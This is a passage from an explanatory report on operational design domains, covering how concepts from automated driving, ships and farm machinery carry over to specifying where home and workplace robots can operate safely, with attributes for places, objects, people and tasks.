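# Operational design domains for general-purpose home and workplace robots

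## What is an operational design domain?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system's makers have designed it to work and claim it works safely. The term comes from automated driving, and engineers have since applied it to ships, trains and farm robots. The idea is harder to apply to general-purpose robots, which take on many tasks, including ones their owners think up after the sale.

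A driverless taxi service in one city might run its cars only inside a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour, and in nothing heavier than light rain. All of these limits except the one on rain come from a stock example in Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary entry. Together they define the conditions under which the operator will vouch for the car. The operator has to show by other means how well the car drives in those conditions.

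The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. It defines the domain as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and can require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent. Because the definition also covers individual features, one car may have several domains. For example, a motorway pilot and a parking function in the same vehicle are unlikely to have the same limits.

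Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, accepts this definition as a starting point but finds it too loose for safety work. The definition doesn't define "operating condition" or "restriction", or explain how the design domain relates to the wider world of which it is a part.

### Operational, design and target domains

People often use one name for three separate things. The operational domain is the set of conditions a system actually meets in use, whether or not anybody designed for them. The design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. The target operational domain, a term from the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the set of conditions in which somebody expects or wants the system to run.

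Suppose the city council wants driverless taxis across the whole borough, all year round. That is the target domain. The mapped streets, daylight and light rain make up the design domain. If a water main bursts and floods one of the mapped streets, the flood is part of the taxi's operational domain, even though neither the council nor the maker specified it. ISO calls the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the current operational domain.

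A design domain specifies a product, while a target domain describes a place, and a buyer can measure any number of products against it. ISO is not quite consistent about which domain is larger. It says in one passage that the target domain often exceeds the design domain, and in another that the design domain of any system working in a place should contain the whole target domain. The second passage reads best as what a buyer should demand, and the first as what the buyer tends to get. ISO also acknowledges that in practice no design domain will cover every attribute and occurrence in the target domain. Where the target domain includes conditions outside the design domain, the developer needs some other protection against the extra risk.

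### The domain as a set

Shakeri puts these relations into elementary set theory. The building block is the domain attribute, a measurable property such as road type, with a list or range of values that it can take. If the attributes are A₁ to Aₙ and their possible values form the sets D₁ to Dₙ, then the operational domain is

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

which is every combination of values there could be. (This is wider than the everyday sense above, since it includes combinations that no car will ever meet.) An ODD specification is a finite collection of statements, each of which compares one attribute with one value. The design domain is then the subset of combinations for which the whole specification comes out true.

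Shakeri's example is a car that may drive only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Leave the speed aside for a moment. Road type has three values (motorway, regional, rural) and the presence of a pedestrian has two, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible situations. The specification admits one of them, a motorway with no pedestrian. The count grows quickly: twenty yes-or-no attributes already give more than a million combinations. Speed is a real number, so once it comes back in, the set is infinite and nobody could list it. The specification still has only three statements:

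(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h).

Monitoring the domain means evaluating this expression on the current values. A motorway, no pedestrian and 55 km/h give "true". Put a person on the carriageway and the same expression gives "false", and that change from true to false is a domain exit. (How a machine could detect the change from its own sensors is a much larger question.)

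The formula does not match the English version exactly. The English allows the car to go "up to" 60 km/h, while the formula requires a speed below 60, so a car doing exactly 60 is inside one domain and outside the other. The difference over pedestrians matters more. The English describes roads where the law prohibits pedestrians, while the formula requires that none be present. If a driver breaks down and walks along the hard shoulder, the road still fits the English description but not the formula, which is closer to what a safety engineer would worry about. Shakeri deliberately simplified the example to introduce the concepts, but the mismatch is a fair illustration of the paper's own criticism of specifications in ordinary language.

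Shakeri's basic rule for conditions that a specification doesn't mention is a "permissive assumption", which means the system may operate at all values of any attribute left out. ISO has a similar rule for zones, where naming a zone includes everything inside it unless the developer explicitly excludes something. Under rules like these, every omission widens the range of conditions the developer claims the system can handle. If the taxi's makers forget to mention smoke, they have claimed that the car can drive through it, even if the car has no sensor that could measure smoke.

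### How the road standards sort conditions

Writing such statements requires an agreed list of attributes. Khastgir (2020) drew one up for the British Standards Institution (BSI) in PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. Its content contributed to the ISO standard, and BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying that standard, removing the parts that the ISO text replaced. The PAS 1883 and ISO taxonomies have the same three top-level groups.

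| Group | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things with a fixed location | Road type, lane width, curve radius, surface, junctions, tunnels |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light, connectivity | Rain in mm/h, wind in m/s, light in lux, mobile signal |
| Dynamic elements | Things that can move, including the vehicle itself | Traffic density, types of road user, animals, own speed |

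An element's group depends on whether it can change location, not on whether it is currently moving. A parked car therefore counts as traffic, while a bridge that opens for ships is scenery because it stays in the same place.

Khastgir includes a sample domain in the form of a checklist. The vehicle may use motorways, A-roads and B-roads but not minor roads, and it may drive on asphalt and concrete but not on cobbles or gravel. It needs at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide, and traffic that keeps to the left. Such a checklist is easy to fill in, but Khastgir points out that it can fall short when one condition depends on another. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. That rule doesn't fit in a single row of a yes-or-no table, but it can be written as a sentence or as a logical formula: not (raining and faster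 than 40 km/h).

Most of the work of specifying a domain goes into measurement. The taxi operator's "light rain" becomes less than 2.5 mm an hour on Khastgir's scale, which continues through moderate, heavy and violent rain to a cloudburst at more than 100 mm an hour. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the specifier must also give the period and area over which the figure is averaged. Khastgir considers a meaningful snowfall rate hard to define and uses visibility instead, so even on public roads some attributes depend on what a person can see. Snow is heavy if it alone cuts visibility to less than half a kilometre.

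Shakeri rightly objects to calling lists like these an "ODD taxonomy". Such a list describes the world without reference to any particular vehicle, whereas a design domain changes whenever engineers change a sensor. Two makers can therefore use the same list and define quite different domains.

### Why a Level 5 vehicle has no limited domain

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself inside its domain while a person stays ready to take over. At Level 4, it no longer needs that person but still has a domain. ISO describes the Level 5 domain as unlimited, with operation possible everywhere. The design domain then equals the whole operational domain, so no road or weather could take the car outside it, and a domain monitor would have nothing to detect.

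*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint ISO and SAE edition of the same text, defines each level by the roles that designers expect the user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle to play, which may differ from how they perform. If a car designed to drive everywhere slides about in snow, it is a bad Level 5 car rather than a Level 4 car. On the permissive reading, a maker who sells a household robot with no stated limits is making much the same claim about its design, intentionally or not.

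### What the maker owes in return

An operational design domain reduces what developers must prove. The taxi's makers need not show that it can cope with mountain passes or blizzards, because they claim nothing about them. *Defining the operating environment*, the University of York's guidance for autonomous vehicles, says they must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then achieves a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by reaching what the guidance calls a minimum risk condition. If they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions, they may have to restrict them further. A narrower domain is easier to defend, but in the same city the vehicle will leave it more often, so the safety case depends more on detecting each exit and reaching a safe state afterward.

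For road vehicles, J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. More generally, it is a stable state that a system reaches to reduce the risk of harm when it cannot continue its task. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that brings the system to that state. ISO calls for monitoring that predicts when the system will reach the boundary of its operational design domain, early enough to act. Near the boundary, the system may move to a minimal risk condition, ask a person to take over, or continue in a degraded mode with reduced performance.

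A minimal risk condition can still carry more risk than society accepts. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its domain and calls a remote operator, who starts to steer it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the automated driving system is in a place it wasn't designed for. Braking hard may stop the car, but the car behind may then hit it. In earlier simulations of a remotely driven car on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, several of the same researchers concluded that simply braking in a straight line could count as unsafe, given their assumptions.

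They propose instead that the domain extend only as far as the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition. Under that rule, a long tunnel with nowhere to pull over might fall outside the taxi's domain even if the taxi drives through it well.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Machinery makers were stating the limits of their products long before driverless cars existed, and two of their terms are similar to the ODD. A machine's intended use is the use its maker describes in the information supplied with it. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use the maker did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour, such as standing on a kitchen chair to change a bulb.

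Intended use overlaps with the design domain, and "for indoor use on dry floors" would fit in either. But intended use is mainly about what people do with the machine and is written for readers of the manual, whereas a domain describes the conditions around the machine in a form that a person or component can check while it is running. The concept of foreseeable misuse adds something a list of conditions leaves out: a maker cannot treat everything beyond the boundary as the customer's fault. Similarly, ISO's road standard calls for test scenarios outside the domain as well as inside it, to guard against misuse of the system in situations it was not made for. As an example, it says the system should reject attempts to switch it on there.

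### Learned policies

Robots for homes and workplaces increasingly run on learned policies, which are controllers trained from data to map sensor readings, often together with an instruction, to robot actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the mugs in the dishwasher".

The phrase "designed to function" does not quite fit such a controller, because its developers choose the training data and the training method but do not write a rule for each situation, and they find out where its abilities end largely by testing it. They can still state a domain, promising that the robot will work under certain conditions, but nothing guarantees that those conditions match the ones in the training data. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data on which the policy was trained,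 and such an input may fall inside or outside the domain. Suppose a maker vouches for its robot in kitchens where only adults are present. A glass kettle of a shape that never occurred in training is out of distribution but still inside the domain. A toddler in the doorway is outside the domain, but if the training videos included many toddlers, an alarm that reacts only to unfamiliar images will not go off.

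## What changes when the idea moves from cars to robots?

The definition needs little rewording for robots. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, replaces SAE's "driving automation system" with "AI system" and adds that the conditions include "all entities relevant", but otherwise changes little. For a mobile robot in a factory, the conditions might include the absence of people, hazardous substances or other machines from the work area. Deciding which conditions to list is much harder than rewording the definition, and it was already hard for cars.

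### The list is long even for roads

In 2017 the American road safety agency NHTSA listed a few things a domain might restrict: road types, geography, speed ranges, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, list the factors they had found relevant in their own work on autonomous vehicles. Their list for the surroundings alone includes road camber, air density, the age of the map data and drivers' customs for deciding who goes first. A second list covers objects and events, including street dining, funeral processions, endangered species, and a bouncing drink can that a sensor might register as a real obstacle. They also list manoeuvres and faults, and call the result "almost certainly incomplete".

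For every combination of surroundings, event, manoeuvre and fault, Koopman and Fratrik want the developer either to declare it out of bounds or to make sure the vehicle handles it. Fifty entries on each of the four lists would make 6.25 million combinations. Developers can't dismiss the odd ones as unlikely, because a thousand taxis driving twenty hours a day will between them meet a once-in-10,000-hours event about twice a day. Some combinations may also be dangerous even after engineers have dealt with each factor separately.

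Restricting a domain makes the problem smaller by excluding some conditions, but its writers can only exclude conditions they have thought of. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that a written domain depends on human understanding of what varies, and that developers use it to shape data collection and testing. A condition the writers overlooked may therefore be missing from the training data and the tests too.

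### Many tasks, and contact as part of them

A car has one job, driving. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) divides it into 21 behaviours across highway, urban and "hub" settings, then combines them with the parameters of the domain to produce families of test scenarios. This method depends on a finite list of behaviours.

A warehouse robot that only moves crates and loads pallets could have a list like that. The list becomes incomplete when a shift supervisor who can talk to the robot asks it to mop up spilled oil. At home this happens all the time. The owner asks the robot to put the mugs in the cupboard one day and to get the cat out from under the sofa the next, a task the maker never paired with any operating conditions. A robot's domain therefore has to cover tasks as well as surroundings, and where users choose the tasks, something has to check each request against the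 domain when it arrives.

Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* similarly contrasts cars, which stay on the road and go forwards, backwards, left and right, with general-purpose humanoids, which people would expect to go anywhere a person can. Agility sells humanoids to warehouses and factories but not yet to households, so it has a commercial reason to stress how hard homes are. Still, its point about range of movement seems right.

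The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) attributes the dangers of household robots less to the kinds of task they perform than to homes being unstructured and human-centred. If that is correct, a maker who limits a robot to putting mugs away reduces the danger less than it seems, because a mug may be full of hot tea or in somebody's hand.

A car is supposed to avoid touching things, so for most purposes its makers need to know where an object is and how it may move. A robot has to grasp, push and lift objects, so its makers also need to know about weight, temperature, fragility and contents. Some of this already applies to roads, and Koopman and Fratrik include how a tanker half full of liquid handles. In a warehouse, a crate may weigh more than the weight on its label. In a care home or a family home, touching a person can be the task itself, as when the robot helps someone out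 of a chair.

Even a rule about which objects the arm may touch can miss a hazard. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot told to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm can follow a collision-free path and still pull the pitcher to the floor. The lamp, cord and pitcher might all be on the list of permitted objects, but the hazard comes from how they are connected. The road taxonomies in the previous section have no obvious category for such connections.

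### Homes have no highway code

Developers can write short specifications for road domains because others have already regulated the roads with lanes, signs and licences. A single line, such as "traffic keeps to the left", describes what thousands of strangers will do.

Many workplaces come close to this, with marked walkways, induction training and a manager who can tell people to stay out of an aisle. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft, defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public is excluded or has restricted access, whereas people of any age or ability may use a service robot. By this definition, a hotel lobby is a workplace but not an industrial environment, and a cleaning robot there may encounter much the same mix of people as a robot in a home.

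A home has rules too, but they are local and mostly unwritten, such as keeping wet things off the piano or leaving the blue cup for the youngest. In the Robotics Center interview *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), Lee says that designers of industrial robots can usually bound the task, the workspace and the population. In a home, he treats children, elderly residents, visitors and pets as the baseline. This report returns later to whether anyone can bound such a place at all.

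### A robot changes the place it works in

A robot can change its surroundings enough to leave its operational design domain just by doing its job properly, whereas a taxi leaves the street more or less unchanged. If a robot's domain is limited to dry floors, mopping the kitchen puts it outside that domain. A warehouse robot can also leave its domain by stacking pallets until the aisle is narrower than its specification allows.

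Farm machinery has this problem on a larger scale. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) notes that mowing or cultivating continuously changes the state of the field, and reports finding no existing standard that fully met the needs of agricultural machinery. Its framework splits the old scenery group into scenery and process. Under "process" it introduces condition-dependent variables, which link a change in an attribute to the event that triggers it and the point at which it ends. In the mopped kitchen, the attribute is "floor wet", and the change is triggered when the mop touches the floor and ends when the floor is dry again.

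This is probably the most useful idea to borrow for household robots, provided the developer chooses the end condition carefully. Felske and colleagues allow a trigger to be an elapsed time, a change of state or some other measurable event. A half-hour timer would also be an easy way to end the "floor wet" restriction, but it would do so even if the floor were still soaked. Tsai and colleagues require evidence about the object itself. In their example, a robot wipes up paint, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and is later told to wipe a pale chair. A task record marked "cleaned" isn't enough evidence that the cloth is clean, and the folded cloth may look clean even if it still has paint on it. The robot should check the cloth, finish washing it or use another.

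Cancelling a task also doesn't undo its effects. A robot that stops halfway through may still be holding a full saucepan. Felske and colleagues observe that farm machines typically work at 20 km/h or less and can halt within a short distance. Household robots are slower still, but a short stopping distance doesn't make it safe to stop while holding a hot pan in mid-air.

### Who chooses the domain

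A robotaxi company chooses its streets and can keep its cars in the depot when snow is forecast. A factory manager has similar control over one building and can survey the floor, move the racking and train the staff before the robot arrives. A household buys a robot designed for homes in general, uses it in one particular home, and keeps changing that home, for example by buying a rug or having a baby. Koopman and Fratrik's list for cars includes changes of owner and relocation, and a second-hand household robot would go through both at once.

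According to Felske and colleagues, OpenODD, a format for road domains from the standards body ASAM, requires the manufacturer to supply a defined domain and the operator to make sure the system is used only within it. A taxi's operator is a company with engineers, but if a robot maker copied the rule, the operator would be whoever was at home.

### What ships add

Ship designers expect people to share control, so they needed a domain that covers people too. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) extends the road concept into an "operational envelope". The envelope has a state space O, which covers conditions outside the ship and aboard it, such as a failed sensor. It also has a function mapping, which assigns each job in each part of that space to the automation, a human or both.

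The state space is the union of the use cases, O = U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₙ. For each function, the designer cuts O into pieces that cover all of it and don't overlap, so that in any state exactly one rule applies. In one worked example, a return voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim has twenty legs and port operations. These reduce to six use cases, and three functions (energy, cargo handling and navigation) need eight mappings between them. An invented home robot might start like this:

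| Function | Conditions | In charge |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between rooms | Floor dry and stairs clear | Robot |
| Moving between rooms | Floor wet or somebody on the stairs | Remote operator |
| Carrying | Load cold and under 2 kg | Robot |
| Carrying | Load hot, or 2 kg and over | Nobody: function switched off |

Rødseth and colleagues then add two time measures. The response deadline, T_DL, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep things safe by itself. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest a human will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. A human can safely leave the controls only if T_DL > T_MR. When several functions run together, the shortest deadline applies.

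At sea, there is often enough time for a person to take over. *Who will be first* (Rødseth, 2022) gives a reaction time of 12 minutes for a ship's crew and 2 seconds for a car. A home robot's tasks fall at both ends of that range. It can put down a shirt it is folding and wait for hours for advice. But if it starts to lose its grip on a bowl of soup, it has well under a second to react, and a remote operator who needs thirty seconds to understand the camera picture cannot help. The robot must be able to handle that task alone or not be allowed to start it. The link to the operator is also a weak point. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection for remotely driven vehicles.

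The timing rule and the division of labour both transfer to robots, as does a test for moving a system somewhere new. In principle, re-approval only requires proving that every new use case is a subset of one already approved. A company opening a second warehouse could compare its floor slopes, aisle widths and crate weights with those of the first. A family moving house could do the same only if somebody measured the new home, and the test wouldn't help with a task that nobody had written down as a use case.

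### Opening a domain by degrees

For a car, a road is either inside the operational design domain or outside it. *A dynamic assessment framework for the safe performance of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery* (Beekes, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, proposes grading a delivery robot's domain by difficulty instead. At the time, nobody could test these robots on public pavements in the Netherlands, and there was little evidence about the risks. A robot would start on the easiest stretches and move to harder ones once it had a safe record. A geofence (a boundary in its navigation software) would keep it out of areas where it was not yet authorised. Companies, researchers, authorities and residents would decide together which areas to authorise.

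Each stretch of pavement gets a position on three axes: fixed surroundings, moving objects and environmental conditions. The straight-line distance between two places in this space,

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²),

then indicates how far safe driving in one place is evidence about the other. The trouble is that a score hides its reasons. A steep, wide path and a flat, narrow one might come out equally difficult, with a distance of zero between them, though a robot that has managed the slope has shown nothing about squeezing past a pram.

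Some of the experts Beekes consulted found the chosen characteristics too generic to be useful, but another view was that the system was better than anything available at the time. According to the thesis, empirical evidence is still needed to turn the difficulty levels into a working framework.

The staged approach would suit a workplace well. A robot could begin in one aisle on the night shift and move to the day shift after performing well. At home, it might handle plastic dishes in an empty kitchen before it works with glass or around guests. The measurements are harder to carry over. Beekes found moving objects the most difficult part to assess even on pavements, where a city can install devices to count them. In a home, the robot would have to collect this data itself, which would involve recording the family.

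Fraunhofer illustrates the wider trade-off by plotting the degree of automation against the openness of the domain. Driverless metro trains and robots in safety cages show that high automation is possible in tightly restricted domains. In very open surroundings, Fraunhofer considers only lower levels generally possible, and its examples include very slow surveillance robots in public spaces. Cages are practical in factories, and Agility says its robots still fall, which it accepts as long as they work behind barriers. In a home, the closest equivalent might be a lockable utility room, where a robot could do the laundry but not much else.

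### Has anyone published a domain for a household robot?

Half a dozen searches of preprints and the web, one of them in Chinese, found no published operational design domain for a household, humanoid or general-purpose robot. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because the searches didn't cover manufacturers' manuals and companies may well keep such documents private.

The sources found approach the problem in other ways. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather (2025) argues that standards bodies should classify humanoids by physical capability, behaviour, context of use and exposure to risk. These categories would supply some of the headings for a specification. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide to humanoids in industry, covers current standards, risks and ways to reduce those risks. An IEEE study of humanoids looks for gaps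 that future standards should fill. The Robot Report stresses that the study was never meant to be a standard.

China's humanoid standards use some of the road vocabulary. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), they call for a "minimum risk condition", meaning that a robot must default to a safe state if it loses its control connection or meets an unfamiliar situation. It might freeze, for example, or slowly lower its arms. But meeting an unfamiliar situation is a different trigger from being outside the domain, as the earlier example of the toddler in the doorway showed.

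Companies have begun selling home robots without waiting for a specification. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, reports that Figure AI put its third humanoid, which takes commands in ordinary language, into homes for early testing in late 2025. A few months earlier, Unitree had begun shipping the R1, a robot capable of working in a home, for $4,900.

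## What must a robot's domain say about places, objects, people and tasks?

In 2011, researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory designed a robot waiter so that they could practise hazard analysis on it. They had no plans to build it, but the analysis required them to write down the conditions the robot could rely on. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) lists these design assumptions, which amount to a short operational design domain.

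The robot waiter works on one flat storey with no stairs. Drinks stand in areas of the bar that the robot knows in advance, in either stiff polystyrene cups with lids or roughly cylindrical plastic bottles, all without handles. The robot waits for a customer to call it and serves one drink at a time. The list covers places, objects and tasks but doesn't limit who the customers are, so on the permissive reading they could include toddlers. It also includes "at home" among the places where the waiter might work, though few households serve drinks in lidded polystyrene cups.

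A general-purpose robot needs the waiter's three headings, another for people, and one that cars hardly need, for the robot's own state and history.

### Places

Most attributes of a room are easy to name and already have a unit.

| Attribute | Unit or category | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Floor surface | Hard, carpet, loose rug, gravel; wet or dry | Wheels slip |
| Slope | Degrees | Robot tips or rolls |
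| Steps and stairs | Height of each step in mm | Robot falls |
| Light | Lux where the robot is working | Cameras miss objects |
| Clearance | Narrowest gap in mm, compared with robot and load | Robot jams or scrapes |
| Clutter | No obvious unit | Robot knocks things over |
| Network connection | Delay in ms, length of dropouts in seconds | Remote help comes too late |

Several of these appear in a hazard checklist in *Building Safer Robots* (2012), by Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, also from UWE. They drew it up by considering how a robot the size of the Care-O-bot 3, a fairly narrow service robot with a folding arm, might move around a factory floor, a restaurant and a home. The checklist includes glass walkways, which a robot may have trouble identifying, and doorways where the floor surface changes.

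It also includes flexible obstacles, such as curtains and tablecloths, which the robot may be able to drive through. A distance sensor can register a curtain across a doorway as a wall, even though a person would walk through it. A tablecloth also gives way, but driving through it may pull plates off the table. A clearance limit therefore needs a note on which obstacles the robot may push aside.

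The domain of a legged robot also needs more detail than "stairs: yes". Prather and Keller (2025) grade how well a robot plans its steps in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of the IEEE Humanoid Study Group. At Level 1, the robot can replan its steps on flat ground with no obstacles. Level 2 adds complicated terrain that doesn't change, and Level 3 adds terrain that changes, including new obstacles and fragile ground. A home staircase seems to be Level 2 terrain when it stays clear, and Level 3 when people may leave things such as shoes on it.

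Clutter is hard to measure because it depends on the task. A worktop full of bowls is a problem for a robot that has to put down a hot tray, but not for one that is sweeping the floor. Neither the floor area that objects cover nor the number of objects is a good measure, since a marble on the stairs is a hazard but covers almost no area, and a full bookcase holds hundreds of objects without getting in anyone's way. It is probably better to leave the word "clutter" out of the specification and use narrower measures tied to a skill, such as the free area needed to put something down, or the number of objects the arm must move to reach its target.

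A domain can also require changes to the place. *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction* (Harper, 2022) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which runs driverless trains on conventional computer technology because its designers removed most interactions from the surroundings. Woodman and colleagues consider that approach neither practicable nor desirable for personal robots. That seems right for large changes such as a fenced track, but many people would make small ones such as removing a rug.

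### Objects

The robot waiter's designers assumed that it could handle every drink in the same way, whether hot, cold or unusually delicate. That is just about plausible if every cup has a lid, but with open cups the robot has to know how full each one is and how hot the contents are. A household can't treat all its objects alike, as a warehouse can with standard crates.

| Attribute | Unit or category | Example of a limit (invented) |
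|---|---|---|
| Mass | kg, with distance from the robot's body | 2 kg at 30 cm |
| Size | mm across the part the robot grips | 20–90 mm |
| Fragility | Force in newtons, or a category | No thin glass |
| Temperature | °C at the surface | Below 45 °C |
| Contents | Empty, solid, powder, liquid; how full | Liquids only under a closed lid |
| Transparency | Opaque, translucent, clear, mirrored | Opaque only |
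| Deformability | Type and amount of deformation | Flat or folded cloth, not crumpled |

Mass is the easiest of these to measure, but a limit in kilograms is incomplete without the distance at which the robot holds the object. A 2 kg pan held 30 cm from the shoulder puts a turning force of about 2 × 9.81 × 0.3 = 5.9 newton-metres on the joint. Holding the same pan at 60 cm doubles the turning force and makes the robot more likely to tip over. Prather and Keller note that R15.08-1, an American safety standard for industrial mobile robots, covers tipping from loads that are too heavy or too far from the base.

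Fragility can be measured as the force at which an object breaks, but the direct way to find that force is to break the object. A maker can do this with a sample of wine glasses, but a robot can't do it with an heirloom vase, so in practice it has to rely on the object's category and a cautious grip.

Deformable objects are the hardest class. *T-DOM* (Blanco-Mulero, Dong and colleagues, 2024) classifies how robots handle things like clothes, cables, bags and meat. It divides deformation into five types according to the forces that cause it: compression (squashing), tension (stretching), bending, torsion (twisting) and shear, where two forces pull in opposite directions along parallel lines. Several can happen at once, as when two arms twist and stretch a towel to wring it out.

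Bending needs a further division because a neatly folded shirt and a crumpled one are both bent. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues call ordered bends structured and measure them by counting folds in a cloth or loops in a rope. They call chaotic bends unstructured and measure them by the work needed to remove them, which depends on how hard a rope's knots are to untie or how many useful points on a cloth, such as a napkin's corners, a gripper can reach. In one of the ten tasks they recorded, a gripper lifts a cloth with two corners showing and lays it down with three showing.

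Counting visible corners is a coarse measurement, as the researchers knew, but they found no simple way to reduce the shape of a cloth to one number. Cloth can bend in infinitely many ways, and part of it is usually hidden from the camera.

T-DOM also covers what the robot does to the object. It sorts motions by the kind of energy that dominates, so shaking out a surgical gown is kinetic and carrying a towel is gravitational. It records whether the gripper holds the object at a point or along a line, whether the object touches something rigid or soft, and whether it slides in the grip. Three of the ten tasks use a towel, which the robot folds in one, carries to a pile in another, and wrings out with two arms in the third. A domain that simply permits towels would allow all three tasks, though they need different motions and one needs a second arm. An entry based on T-DOM could permit only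 a towel with at most two folds, carried slowly by one arm and put down on a flat surface.

T-DOM wasn't made for safety specifications, though, and it leaves permanent deformation and breakage for future work. A household would complain about such damage, for example a torn sleeve or a burst bag of flour. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues also marked the changes between actions by hand, so a robot would still need a way to recognise the categories itself. The taxonomy describes only the cloth, so it wouldn't show that a toddler was under a blanket.

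### People

The domain should cover the number of people nearby, their distance from the robot in metres, their ages (in bands, since the robot won't know exact ages), their training and their vulnerability. It should also cover pets, by species and weight.

A minimum distance is of little use without a speed. Woodman and colleagues turned a requirement from a machinery standard, ISO 13855, into a rule that a robot can apply while moving:

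speed × stopping time + minimum distance < distance to the person.

They also found that, in simulation, their safety software took an average of 218 milliseconds to restrict the robot's motors after a person stood in front of it. In that time, the robot would travel about 3.3 cm at its limit of 0.15 metres a second, or about 33 cm at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, before any braking.

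Robots that balance on two legs need more room because they can fall over. Current humanoids in the database that Prather and Keller use average 163 cm and 66 kg. With its arms at its sides, a robot of that height that fell without bending could hit somebody a metre and a half away. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap anything or anyone underneath, including pets, toddlers and elderly people.

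Their report also grades robots by whom they must be able to interact with. It calls this interaction complexity and gives it five levels.

| Level | Who or what the robot deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody: full separation | Industrial robot behind a fence |
| 1 | Other robots | Warehouse fleet |
| 2 | Trained people | Robot beside workers on an assembly line |
| 3 | Untrained people | Pavement delivery robot, possible home assistant |
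| 4 | Vulnerable people | Robot around children, older people or patients |

A separate scale, from 0 to 5, describes the type of interaction, from none, through messages between machines, to physical contact with people. The two scales are more useful together than alone. For example, a robot that reminds an 85-year-old to take her tablets and one that lifts her out of bed are both at Level 4 for complexity, but only the second involves physical contact.

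Prather and Keller offer the levels as examples for a future standards committee, and they accept that a single scale limits how useful a classification can be. Home domains show this limit. Their example for Level 3 includes future home assistants, but a home belongs at Level 4 if there is a child in it or a grandparent comes to lunch. A maker who claims only Level 3 would have to keep the robot switched off whenever either is present.

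The scale also combines training and vulnerability in a single ranking, though they are separate properties. A man who has used a robotic arm from his wheelchair for ten years may be physically vulnerable and know the machine better than its installer does. The scale also omits supervision. The report describes "mediated" surroundings, where trained people take the lead among untrained ones, but none of the five levels covers them, so a toddler holding a parent's hand gets the same grade as a toddler alone. The levels also leave out how many people are present and how far away they are, and there is no level for pets, despite the warning about falls.

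They also leave out how people behave. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) make a similar complaint about ISO 13482:2014, the safety standard for personal care robots. They argue that the standard treats the hazards of public places as the same as those of homes and offices, and so neglects crowds, social norms (including how close to come to people) and misbehaviour. Their paper is about public spaces, but all three can matter in a home too, for example during a child's birthday party.

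Vulnerability is the one attribute here that is hard to measure. Age is a rough substitute, but a healthy adult becomes vulnerable when she falls asleep on the floor or climbs a stepladder, and a camera can't detect osteoporosis. The household could tell the robot who lives there, though this wouldn't cover visitors. The cautious default is to treat every unknown person as vulnerable, but then the robot works at its slowest speed whenever there are guests.

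### Tasks

If a maker's list of approved tasks includes "clean the kitchen", the robot might wash up, wipe the worktop, mop the floor, throw away leftovers or descale the kettle. It may find a knife in the sink, a pan that is still hot or a tablet somebody left beside the bread bin. If it uses bleach on a surface and then an acidic descaler, the mixture can give off chlorine gas. The instruction doesn't specify which jobs to do, how to handle these objects and chemicals, or whether the work is finished when the crumbs are gone or only when the oven is clean, and owners differ on that.

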